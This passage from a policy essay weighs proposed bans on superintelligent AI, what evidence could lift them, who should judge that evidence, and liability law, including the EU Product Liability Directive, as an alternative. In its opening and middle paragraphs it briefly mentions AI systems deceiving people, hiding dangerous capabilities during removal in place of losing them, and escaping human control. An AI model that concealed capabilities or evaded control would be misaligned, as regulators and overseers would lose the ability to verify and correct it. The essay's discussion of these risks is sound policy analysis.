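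The bill, too, presupposes capabilities that nobody yet has. It also bans systems with a "precursor" trait, such as an ability to deceive humans. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie on request, so the ban could cover most of them unless the regulator found a way to distinguish dangerous deception from harmless deception. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that current models already have another of the listed traits, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and that the sponsors' own press release says so. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would have the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but, as with unlearning, a developer might only hide them.

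### What proof would lift a ban

Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist who supported the 2025 statement, wants researchers to work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people" (Fortune, 2025). Taken literally, this is a guarantee that a system could not harm anyone in any situation, and nobody can prove that without an exact definition of harm.

AI developers cannot use repeated trials to estimate the chance of human extinction, the way airlines can learn from thousands of safe flights. They could test weaker models instead, but those models' good behaviour might not carry over to a much more capable one.

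Scientific consensus is easier to observe than safety, but the statement does not specify how many experts must agree or who counts as an expert. Suppose 80% of specialists thought a design was safe and 20% expected it to escape human control. A company could call that a broad consensus, but anyone who takes the minority seriously would refuse to. Public support is simpler to measure. A survey quoted in a comment on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) found that 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI at least until it is proven safe, and only 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

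Somebody would also have to judge the evidence. Developers know the systems best but would profit from approval. A U.S. Senate bill from September 2025 would have a government programme test advanced systems and advise Congress on whether they could reach superintelligence or escape control. Deploying a system in breach of the bill would cost at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office describes a draft House bill that instead provides for independent verification organisations. A government programme or an independent organisation would be more impartial than a developer, but would still have no test today that could settle the question.

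One objection is that a condition nobody can meet amounts to a permanent ban. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, in effect accepts this description by calling the statement an unequivocal call for a global ban and not a temporary pause. Sanders and Casar avoid the objection by making their ban openly permanent. Critics also argue that a ban would give up benefits on the basis of speculation. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* reports an analysis by Daniel Castro, who compares the fear of superintelligence with past fears of telescopes and calculators.

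The reply is that a permanent ban would be the right result if nobody can show that superintelligence is safe. *The Problem* (2024), published by MIRI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. If that is right, a condition that is never met would prevent the catastrophe by keeping the ban in place. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) argues that governments should not wait for another warning before acting.

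The reply is sound if its premise about the danger is right, but it doesn't justify leaving the condition vague. If safety can be shown, a clear condition gives companies a reason to pay for the missing science, because they can't sell anything until it exists. (New Jersey's smart-gun law instead rewarded people who kept the technology off the market.) If the condition is vague, a company can't tell what to research, and the decision may depend on who holds office when the company applies. A ban in one country also does little if developers elsewhere continue. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledges that some people oppose a domestic pause without an international agreement, and the bill would direct the US government to seek one.

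### Paying for harm instead

Liability law doesn't have to specify a technology in advance. If a chatbot falsely accuses a dentist of fraud, a court can order compensation without deciding whether the company should have used retraining, unlearning or a filter. The company can pick whichever method prevents the most harm for the money. Liability works best when the victim knows about the harm, can connect it to the system, and can sue a company that can pay.

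A rejected job applicant who sues may fail at the start, because proving that a biased model caused the rejection may require an explanation that nobody can provide. The missing capability then protects the defendant unless the law shifts the burden of proof.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive eases the claimant's burden of proof in some cases. It applies to software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, provided the claimant shows that this is likely. But the directive covers only death, injury, and damage to property or data, so it does not help someone who lost only a job or a loan.

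The directive also lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. An AI company could therefore escape liability because no test for the defect existed. Member states can remove this defence in some circumstances. Companies would then pay for defects they could not have found, which is hard on them but gives them a reason to look for better tests. A duty of care limited to foreseeable harm gives them less reason to look, since a company owes nothing for a failure it could not foresee.

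Liability is weakest for catastrophes. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets could spend $1 billion to reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution would save society $5 billion on average. But the developer can lose no more than $20 billion, so it would save itself only $100 million on average and has no financial reason to take the precaution. Compulsory insurance could raise the amount available to victims, but insurers would have to price a risk that nobody knows how to measure.
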